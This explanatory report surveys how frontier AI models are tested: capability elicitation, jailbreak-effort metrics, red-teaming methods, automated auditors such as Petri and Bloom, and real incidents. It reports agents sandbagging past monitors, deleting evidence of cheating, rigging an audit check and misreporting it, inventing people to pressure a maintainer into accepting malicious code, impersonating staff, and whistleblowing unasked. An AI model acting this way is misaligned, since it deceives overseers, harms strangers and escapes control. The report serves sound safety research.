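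Further training can give a model new abilities as well as reveal ones it already has. The team trained the model on specialist biology material and 264 hacking challenges using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. They built one set of exercises around spotting errors in laboratory procedures, because that was where the model was furthest behind experts. The model improved at this but still did worse than the experts. Its gain in cybersecurity was so small that it could be due to chance, and no version of the model could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

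The retrained model's results were close to or below those of o3, an OpenAI model the company had rated below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests it beat o3 only once, by one point. On SecureBio's tests it was about level with o3, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model, with browsing. In cybersecurity it never beat o3. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High, and the company released it.

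Few attackers could match the training methods, which makes this a demanding test. The comparison with other open models is less even because the team did not retrain those models, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. But the training sets were fairly small and the tools simple, so a more elaborate effort might have made gpt-oss more capable of harm. The conclusion also holds only for a limited time, because attackers can keep the model for years and apply methods that did not exist in 2025. Wallace and colleagues also warn that if developers compare each release only with existing models, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps that each look harmless.

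### Expert judgment and comparison with people

Anthropic had specialists develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1, because a high score on questions doesn't show that a plan would work. The specialists mostly used a helpful-only version with web search, and rated the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few judges disagreeing this much, a different group could easily produce a different result.

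The reviewers also found that the model made scaling errors of tenfold or more, presented guesses as figures and overstated what its designs could achieve. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward. A test in which experts guide the model may therefore overstate what a novice could do with it.

Anthropic ran a harmless exercise to test whether the model can replace rare expertise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts on plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The experts' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. The model may have made up for much of the missing expertise, but five teams are too few to establish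 this, and no team worked without the model for comparison.

A later exercise, for Mythos 5.2, estimated how much time the model saved. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders thought people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants believed they couldn't have finished within the allowed 16 hours without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These comparisons rely on graders' and participants' judgments about what would have happened without the model.

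In a controlled trial, a second group works without the model, so researchers don't have to imagine how people would do without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 people had only the internet.

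Over eight weeks, the participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Each did the tasks alone, and the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The participants received safety training, but nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to pick.

Only four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The results for individual tasks were somewhat more informative. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers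 tracked.

Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value under their statistical model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have raised the chance of success considerably or lowered it slightly, but they probably did not triple it.

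Novices had trouble getting good answers, which partly explains the result. Models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped. This is a reason to be cautious about participants' impressions in Anthropic's exercises, because those participants also had to guess what the other condition would have been like.

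The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable, so its result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. An eight-week laboratory trial is also hard to repeat for every release. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices at a computer instead. It gave written and multiple-choice questions to 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy, and longer technical tasks to 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience. This kind of study is easier to repeat, but it can't show whether a novice could keep cells alive.

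### When a tester may stop

Testers can stop looking for an ability once the model has shown it, and a developer can stop earlier by assuming the model has it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which is above High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later confirmed that the model had reached it. Assuming an ability is present lets a developer move on to strengthening and testing the safeguards, but some restrictions will be unnecessary if the assumption is wrong.

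Stopping is harder to justify after the model has failed at the task. Before stopping, testers should match the likely attackers, as the EU code requires. They should also try several methods until none brings much improvement, since a method can be useless in one field and valuable in another, as browsing was for gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, none of the extra methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. Such a plateau is reassuring only if the best score is far below the limit, since another four-point gain could otherwise reach it.

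The release date often determines how much testing a model gets. SecureBio had 15 working days between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, fewer than the 20 that the EU code suggests for most evaluations, and OpenAI replaced the model versions partway through testing. Anthropic may also skip expensive work, such as trials with human participants, for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This saves effort if an earlier model of similar ability was tested thoroughly. But if a developer skips this work for several models in a row, small gains in ability can add up while the evidence gets older.

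### How these tests mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Most of the cybersecurity failures that Wallace and colleagues observed came from general mistakes, such as managing time poorly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Better software around the model might fix some of these without any change to the model. Attempts to remove refusals can also fall short. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

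A model may also fail a test deliberately, which testers call sandbagging. It has an opportunity to do so if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Developers look for sandbagging partly by reading the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. This shows that the model is able to sandbag, but not that it is inclined to. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But if a monitor can miss sandbagging that researchers asked for, it might also miss sandbagging that nobody asked for, so finding none is limited evidence that a model doesn't sandbag.

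Testers can partly counter deliberate failure by training the model further and rewarding correct answers. This fails if the model never tries, because there are then no correct answers to reward. Testers can also compare a model's results on dangerous subjects with its results on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, since an unexplained gap would be a reason to investigate.

Proxy tasks can be easier or harder than the real task. Hong and colleagues point out that leading models outperform experts on biology benchmarks, yet such models gave novices only modest help in the laboratory. The automatic grading in Anthropic's test of evading DNA-order screening may reject designs that would work and accept others that would not produce a functioning virus, and Anthropic plans to drop it. Failure on an easier task suggests that a model can't do the real one, and success on a harder task suggests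 that it can, but the opposite results are weak evidence. OpenAI's simulated networks were simpler than those of real companies, so gpt-oss's failure there was more informative than success would have been.

Using AI models as testers is another source of error. They can hold far more conversations than people can, but their safety training may lead them to refuse to play the attacker. Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, argue that such refusals make the risk look lower than it is. When they used an AI tester that stayed in the role, all eight models tested ended up carrying out illegal tasks that models often refused when asked directly. The tools were simulated and AI models scored the harm, so the results are stronger evidence that the models will help with such tasks than that their help would be dangerous in practice.

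### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

Safeguard tests often produce a pass rate, the share of attacks that the model resists. For a severe harm, it is more useful to know how much effort an attacker needs to succeed once. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For two models from November 2026, the figures are 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons with GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2%, respectively, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Even against a model that resists 98.6% of attempts, as Astra does for chemical weapons, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts if the attempts were independent.

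Real attempts are far from independent. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, 4,508 entrants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 people broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every entrant had sent the average of over 1,200 messages, and every message had the same chance of working, practically everyone would have succeeded. Some entrants presumably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill and the reuse of successful methods probably matter too. If so, a beginner's success rate would be below 2.8% and an expert's would be above it.

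A weapon takes many steps to make, so an attacker needs a way past a model's safeguards that works repeatedly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) contrasts such reusable methods with a one-off toxic answer, which gives an attacker little to work with. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a reusable method. Davies reported that they had broken every leading system they tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A test that recorded only whether the safeguards broke would not have shown this 42-fold increase.

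OpenAI accounts for attackers' effort by setting a number of attempts and counting a defence as successful only if GPT-6 Astra gives no unsafe help in any of them. The attackers adapt to the model's answers, which makes the test harder to pass than a fixed list of prompts. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past their safeguards reliably and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Unlike a percentage, this cost is something developers can compare with an attacker's budget or likely gain, but it falls sharply once someone shares a working method.

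Attackers can also choose a different model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September 2026 test in which the AI company Scale put 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks to six models. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave usable offensive help on 44% of them. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. Strong safeguards on one model may therefore only send attackers to another, though perhaps a less capable one. An AI judge scored the answers, and each test was a single message, so the figures don't measure how well the models would resist a persistent attacker.

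Scale's scoring method tries to measure how much each answer would help the user. Graders judge the request before they read the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then ask what the user would still have to supply. Working code helps more than an explanation because the user only needs a target and doesn't have to write the code. The graders score whole conversations, since several harmless-looking answers can add up to a usable tool. They also count it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request. Most people who ask for help with computer security are defending systems, and a model that refused every security request would get a perfect score on a test containing only malicious ones.

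## Searching for failures nobody has named

Explorers have no description of the harm they are looking for, so what they find depends heavily on who they are and what their instructions and pay encourage. At first, all the explorers were people. Developers now also use AI models that hold hundreds of test conversations with a new model. Some of the most alarming discoveries of 2026 came from tests designed to measure something else.

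### Recruiting explorers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large search by Anthropic. The company recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say something harmful. When the researchers grouped the attempts by similarity, they found expected clusters, such as requests for offensive remarks, and a few surprising ones, including a small cluster about animal abuse and another of subtle attempts to draw out misinformation.

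The search also had gaps. The models had learned partly from computer code, yet the researchers saw no attempt to obtain a harmful program. Anthropic's staff found in informal tests that a model would produce offensive material if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the recruits' data didn't contain that attack. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts, which narrowed the search. Some recruits asked for instructions for making drugs or bombs, and the researchers didn't know whether those recruits could tell a working recipe from a useless one.

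OpenAI relied more on specialists. It began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, according to *FMF AI Red Teaming* (2023) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. Ahmad and colleagues explain that the company chooses experts to suit each model. It prioritized fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and experience with misleading pictures and bias for DALL-E 3. It also considers testers' ages, languages and locations.

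This way of recruiting is partly circular, because OpenAI's staff, who know the model best, usually decide which areas matter before they look for experts in them. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the experts can widen the list of areas once they start. A planner could go further by reserving a few places for people from fields that nobody has yet connected with the model.

Testers' training also affects what they count as a finding. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Twenty of them saw the work as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and cared about the success rate and variety of attacks. The other two, who had a background in language processing, treated it as detecting predefined kinds of bad content, such as hate speech.

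All 22 interviewees had backgrounds in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. Nineteen studied only single messages, so they could not find failures that develop over a long conversation. One interviewee had asked a model in two languages whether long phone use would damage their eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to keep using the phone. Someone who reads only one of the languages could not have noticed the difference. Another interviewee's team collected prompts about social stigmas and kept only those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

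These interviews show how people make their choices, but not how much those choices cause them to miss. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same model to groups with different backgrounds and compare what each group finds. Most of the interviewees were doctoral students, and only three of the people who accepted an invitation worked in industry, so company red teams may differ.

### Briefing and paying them

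Ganguli and colleagues gave their recruits a short list of example topics but let them choose others, and deliberately didn't define harm. They asked recruits to write down a plan before starting and to stay on one subject per conversation. After each message, the recruit saw two possible answers and picked the worse one, so every message had two chances to produce a bad answer.

If the researchers had mentioned computer code in the instructions, somebody would probably have tried it. They left it out because they thought more prescriptive instructions would make people less creative, and they admit they don't know the right balance. They suggest combining free exploration with a list of known attack types. If a team does both, it makes sense to explore first, because people who have read the list will find it hard to ignore.

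A brief can also give testers a question instead of a topic, such as the one Ahmad and colleagues suggest, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" An ordinary chat window encourages testers to explore, while a form for labelling answers steers them towards set tasks. Testing an early version of the model without safeguards may reveal more about what it can do, but some of the findings will be out of date when the finished product is ready.

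The way recruits are paid can undermine good instructions. The Mechanical Turk recruits earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so they made more money by working faster. Some used a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter. With 50 groups and 26 letters, one such template produces 1,300 attempts, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of how widely a team has searched. Paying by the hour, as Anthropic did for 17 recruits from another website, at least removes the reward for repetition.

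### Recognising a finding as new

After a campaign, OpenAI's staff check which examples fall under the company's existing policies. If no policy covers an example, they have to decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. This is a practical way to spot a new kind of harm, but broad policies can make a new problem look familiar. OpenAI's rules covered sycophancy, for instance, but none of its tests did. A team should therefore also check whether any existing test would have caught the example.

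Some findings can matter even if they are not harmful in themselves. GPT-4's testers discovered that the model could encode and decode text in base64 and similar schemes, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could disguise text so that another model could recover it. The testers might not have recorded that observation if their reporting form had room only for harmful answers. OpenAI usually asks testers to record the whole exchange, a level of risk and the reasons for their rating, which makes staff more likely to see why something odd might matter.

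Fixed categories can also hide new findings. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers label each of 1,000 sampled conversations with up to two of 20 topics, and the reviewers often chose "Other". Ganguli and colleagues concluded that a fixed list was unlikely to be comprehensive. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe one practitioner who set 22 categories before testing and another who sorted real conversations into six types afterwards. Setting categories in advance makes results easier to compare, while sorting afterwards leaves room for unexpected findings but depends more on the sorter's judgment.

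Reviewers often disagree about whether anything went wrong, so one reviewer seeing no problem is a weak reason to drop a finding. Ganguli and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa to measure how much reviewers agreed on the success of attacks. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The score was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure.

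### Paying the public for surprises

A bounty pays anyone who sends in a good enough example. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran for five weeks in August and September 2025. Palisade asked for cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a computer's command line) pursued goals their users didn't intend. Entrants sent a prompt and a packaged computer environment to run it in. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in each environment, used an AI judge to pick out real misbehaviour, and had people choose the winners.

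The contest received 295 submissions and awarded nine prizes worth $3,750 in total. The top prize, $1,000, went to a puzzle that the agent was supposed to solve without writing a program. The agent wrote one anyway. When the game detected the cheating and created a file to record it, the agent tried to delete the file.

In another winning entry, the agent had to audit a list of transactions and get its report past a checking program. Because of a bug, the audit software reported no suspicious transactions, which the checker rejected as too few. The agent lowered the threshold for suspicious transactions from 10,000 to 1,000 and changed the total in the report from 0 to 5. It later fixed the bug but never restored the original threshold, which only two of the five transactions would have met. When asked afterwards how it had done the job, it said it couldn't share that.

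Under the rules, entrants were supposed to submit something new and avoid well-known cases such as cheating at chess. The top prize still went to an entry about cheating at a game, though the attempt to destroy the evidence was new. The other rules may explain this. An entry had to be easy for a non-expert to grasp, explainable in two or three sentences and likely to spread online, so it would have been hard to win with a slow or subtle failure, even a new one.

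Entrants could rework a prompt until the agent misbehaved, and Palisade did not test variations, so the contest does not measure how often such behaviour occurs. It was, however, a cheap source of leads. Palisade published the submissions, so other researchers can look for neglected ideas among the 286 that won nothing.

### Models that write the attacks

People search for failures slowly, and reading harmful material can distress them. Perez and colleagues (2022) automated the search by having one language model write attacks on another. Ganguli and colleagues explain that the method started from an existing collection of hostile conversations between people and chatbots. The search found groups of people whom the target chatbot discussed offensively, and cases where it leaked private training data.

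Developers can train the attacking model through reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever an attack works. An attacker trained this way tends to repeat itself. Suppose it knows three tricks, which succeed 60%, 50% and 10% of the time. If it uses each trick in a share q of its attacks, and s is that trick's chance of success, its average reward is

q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + q₃s₃

The average is 0.4 if the attacker uses the tricks equally often and 0.6 if it uses only the first. Each switch from another trick to the first raises the average, so training pushes the attacker to use only the first. The developer then learns nothing about the second, which works almost as well. The recruits who used a template of insults had a similar incentive, except that their pay rewarded speed.

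A reward for variety changes the result. Suppose the developer subtracts from each attack's reward half the share of attacks that use the same trick:

q₁(s₁ − q₁/2) + q₂(s₂ − q₂/2) + q₃(s₃ − q₃/2)

Repeating the first trick now scores only 0.1. The best mix uses the three tricks for about 53%, 43% and 3% of attacks and scores 0.3. The success rate falls from 60% to 54%, but the developer sees all three weaknesses. Doubling the penalty raises the third trick's share to 18% and cuts the success rate to 47%. A developer who wants to find more kinds of weakness should therefore accept an attacker that fails more often.

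*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, which OpenAI published alongside the paper by Ahmad and colleagues, presents a method of this kind. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Research on Red Teaming Methods* describes it as a way to generate varied tests at scale. A language model first proposes many different attack goals. An attacker model then earns rewards for reaching a goal and for using a different approach from its earlier attempts.

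The benefit depends on how the software measures variety. If it compares only wording, the attacker can earn the bonus by rephrasing one idea. Collections compiled by people have the same weakness. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had used a well-known set of more than 100 harmful actions and found that most entries were reworded versions of the same actions.

The attacker also needs a way to detect success, usually a program that recognises harms somebody has defined. Rewarding variety then uncovers more routes to those harms but no new kinds of harm. Using a model to generate the goals widens the range somewhat, but most of its suggestions will be harms that people have already written about.

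### How Petri explores a model

Some failures appear only when a model works through a long task with tools. Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the search for such failures. A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a plain description of a situation to explore. For example, the target model might work inside a company and be asked to summarise documents for a meeting, with evidence of wrongdoing hidden among them.

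An AI model called the auditor reads the seed, makes a plan and simulates everyone and everything the target interacts with. It writes the target's standing instructions, sends messages as the user and invents tools, such as an email account. When the target opens a file or sends an email, the auditor makes up the result. The researcher therefore does not have to build a real environment, and the auditor can respond to actions the researcher did not expect.

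If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try something else. It can also write the opening words of the target's reply and let the target continue. Rolling back saves time, but it makes it harder to tell from the results how often a failure would occur in ordinary use. Finding a failure on the fifth attempt at a conversation proves that it can happen, but an ordinary user might still never see it.

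When the conversation ends, another model, the judge, scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the most worrying ones. Anthropic has found the tool most useful when people both track the scores and read transcripts carefully.

In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the best overall scores for misaligned behaviour, at around 0.15 (lower is better), with Claude slightly ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two others had the worst, between about 0.42 and 0.44. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly produce the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. A score of 0.44 therefore does not mean that 44% of conversations went wrong.

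Anthropic called the trial very provisional. Its model came first on its own test, but that model tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which makes its score harder to trust. The models are now more than a year old, so the details of how they failed are more useful than the ranking.

Several models, working as agents in fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without asking anyone. Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Removing the model's explicit freedom to act on its own had the largest effect. GPT-5's average whistleblowing score, for example, fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Models were also less likely to report wrongdoing when the company's leaders were not involved in it.

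Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that they were following a familiar story pattern more than any consistent goal of preventing harm. Such a model might accuse innocent people, especially since it often has only some of the facts.

Version 2, from January 2026, added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. They cover situations such as several models colluding, or a model holding private information that could clear someone of blame. Anthropic also rewrote old seeds and added a program that sends the auditor's implausible messages back for rewriting, so that models would recognise fewer scenarios as tests. These changes also made the temptations less obvious and moved them later in the conversation, and some models missed them. A lower score for acting without permission may therefore mean that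 a model never noticed the opportunity.

In version 3 of Petri, Anthropic made the auditor and the target separate components so that users can adapt each one. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. Version 3 also works with Bloom, a tool for studying one behaviour in depth. Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people outside the company would see Petri's results as neutral.

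### Does it find unknown failures?

Anthropic argues that a larger and more varied collection of seeds raises the odds of finding failures nobody has seen before. That is probably true, but people write the seeds with failures in mind. Anthropic advises them to brainstorm widely, including about situations that are not yet plausible, to draw on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, and then to discard ideas that seem unlikely to be informative. Trying the drafts on older models, which misbehave more readily, can help.

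This filtering is sensible for building a reliable test, but it could hurt a search for unknown failures. If a failure first appears in a new model, the seed that would reveal it may produce nothing on an older model, so the seed's writer may throw it away.

The judge narrows the search further. If a model does something new and harmful that none of the scoring categories covers, its transcript gets low scores and falls to the bottom of the list, where probably nobody reads it. A model with an odd fondness for goblins would do well in every category that Anthropic listed for the first trial.

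There is some evidence that audits can also find failures nobody has named. The auditor improvises, and the target can respond in any way. A list of known harms would probably not have included a model reporting a company for dumping clean water. In the second round of tests, people who read the transcripts noticed that xAI's Grok 4 often took drastic steps on its own and then misrepresented them when questioned. The judge's scores did not show this connection because it scored unrequested action and deception separately.

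Both examples are new variants of already named failures. Anthropic had described whistleblowing in its report on Claude 4 before it released Petri. The examples support the more modest claim that Petri finds unexpected forms of familiar failures and the conditions that bring them out.

Reading a random sample of the transcripts outside the worst-scoring group would make the tool better at finding new kinds of failure. In the second round, each model produced 362 transcripts. If researchers read only the 20 with the worst scores, and an unnamed failure appears in five of the other 342, they will miss it. If they also read 60 of the 342 at random, they have about a 62% chance of finding at least one of the five, provided they recognise the failure. A more direct way to check the search is to run it on models with deliberately planted flaws, as the test collection AuditBench does.

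### Discoveries during other tests

Some discoveries are accidental. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff had given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block misuse to see the models' full abilities.

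On 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems. Staff found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour, and its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

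The institute then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, which involved seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, and two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The Mythos 5 figure, about 21% of runs, can't serve as a failure rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

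Parts of the test also encouraged the behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs an error in the prompt implied that they could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI doesn't know when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how much it believed the situation was fictional.

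Rule-breaking to finish a task was already a known failure, and Palisade's contest had produced several small examples a year earlier. AISI had not anticipated that an agent would go as far as sustained, unprompted deception of real people. The test's results would not have revealed this, since they recorded only whether agents solved the challenge. A general network alarm revealed it, and people and software then read the records of every run.

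Organisations affected by AI agents' behaviour have also published findings. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October 2026, while an outside company, Trajectory Labs, was testing alignment (broadly, whether a model acts as people intend). Agents probed the website of Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff. They did not access any private data.

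Some failures are found by coincidence. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test of models' hacking skills in which Irregular invented a target company whose name happened to match a real web domain. In most runs the models attacked only the simulated network, but in a handful they tried to get into the real site without being instructed to. Because their instructions did name the company, some of these attempts may have been mistakes about the target rather than disregard for limits.

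A search that covers only the finished model will miss some incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become such an evaluator, but its point about timing also applies to a company's own search for failures.

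Open internet access made AISI's discovery possible, but it also put strangers at risk without their consent. The institute now requires staff to justify such access for each test, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works. A simulation like Petri's would be safer, and people can now write seeds that include a stubborn maintainer, though probably nobody would have thought to before these incidents. AISI is also checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

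## Measuring how often a discovered failure occurs

One transcript can prove that a model sometimes deceives its users. But to learn whether this happens in one conversation in a hundred or one in ten million, a developer has to estimate the failure's prevalence, the share of real uses in which it occurs.

### From one transcript to a rate

In one real programming session, an AI agent had to update a set of software tests. It failed to convert one, deleted it, and told the user it had converted the tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce measured how often this kind of behaviour occurs.

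A tester normally starts by trying to reproduce the failure, running the model many times from the point just before it went wrong. If it fails in 30 of 50 reruns, the situation often causes the failure. If it never fails again, the original failure may have been a rare chance result, or it may have depended on something missing from the transcript, such as the contents of a file. The tester can then change one detail at a time to find out what the failure depends on.

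The tester also has to describe the behaviour precisely enough for someone else to recognise it. Transluce had a Claude model draft a rubric from a rough description and some annotated transcripts, which people then reviewed and rewrote. The rubric defined the behaviour and gave a procedure for deciding whether it was present, along with worked examples. "Overselling" covered claims that work was more complete or better checked than it was. "Monitor evasion" covered weakening the checks on the agent's work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code straight into a live product.

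An AI judge then applied the rubrics to about 8,600 real sessions. Testers should finalize the rubric and the judge before counting, because changing them afterwards makes it easy to bias the result towards the one they want, even unintentionally.

The measured rates depended heavily on which sessions were used. In SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two collections differ in their users and tasks, and perhaps in their models, so neither collection's rates apply to coding agents in general. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random subset.

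A failure rate also needs a unit, because the same model looks worse when failures are counted per conversation than per reply. Zhang counted sessions, while OpenAI usually counts single replies. If each reply independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, a conversation with 20 replies has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing a failure.

### Rates on invented scenarios

Researchers often lack a large collection of real transcripts for the behaviour they want to measure. Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom generates test conversations from a description of the behaviour. Unlike Petri, it tests one named behaviour across many scenarios without rewinding any of them. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it.

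Bloom works in four stages:

- **Understanding.** An AI model reads the description and any example transcripts, and works out how the behaviour might appear and why it matters.
- **Ideation.** The model writes detailed scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out, including the user, the target model's instructions and the surrounding tools.
- **Rollout.** An agent acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and inventing the tools' responses. It stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches a set length.
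- **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. It differs from the elicitation probability of Jones and colleagues, which applies to one fixed prompt. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, including sycophancy towards delusional users and resistance to being shut down. They ran 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and repeated this three times.

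To check that Bloom detects what it should, the researchers secretly instructed models to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as flattering people or defending the moral worth of objects. Neither the agent running the conversations nor the judge could see these instructions. Bloom clearly distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

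This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong tendency, but much weaker evidence that it can detect rare failures, because each test had only 50 conversations. A behaviour that appears once in 1,000 conversations would be absent from about 95% of such sets.

The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A judge can rank transcripts perfectly and still score them all two points too high, which would push many over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore checked the ends of the scale separately and found that Opus 4.1's scores and people's scores agreed most consistently there. They had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying Claude models' mistakes, which probably helped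 Opus 4.1.

Even with a perfect judge, the elicitation rate would not be the prevalence. Bloom writes scenarios to provoke the behaviour, and most real conversations offer no such provocation. The prevalence is a sum over all the situations that arise in real use:

prevalence = sum of (share of real use in each situation × failure rate in that situation)

Bloom estimates how often a model fails in situations it invents, but not how often such situations arise in real use. Suppose a model encourages delusions in 30% of Bloom's conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the model also failed on 30% of those messages, it would fail on about 3 in 100,000 messages overall. If Bloom's scenarios are much more provocative than the real messages, and the model fails on only 3% of the real ones, the overall rate drops to about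 3 in a million.

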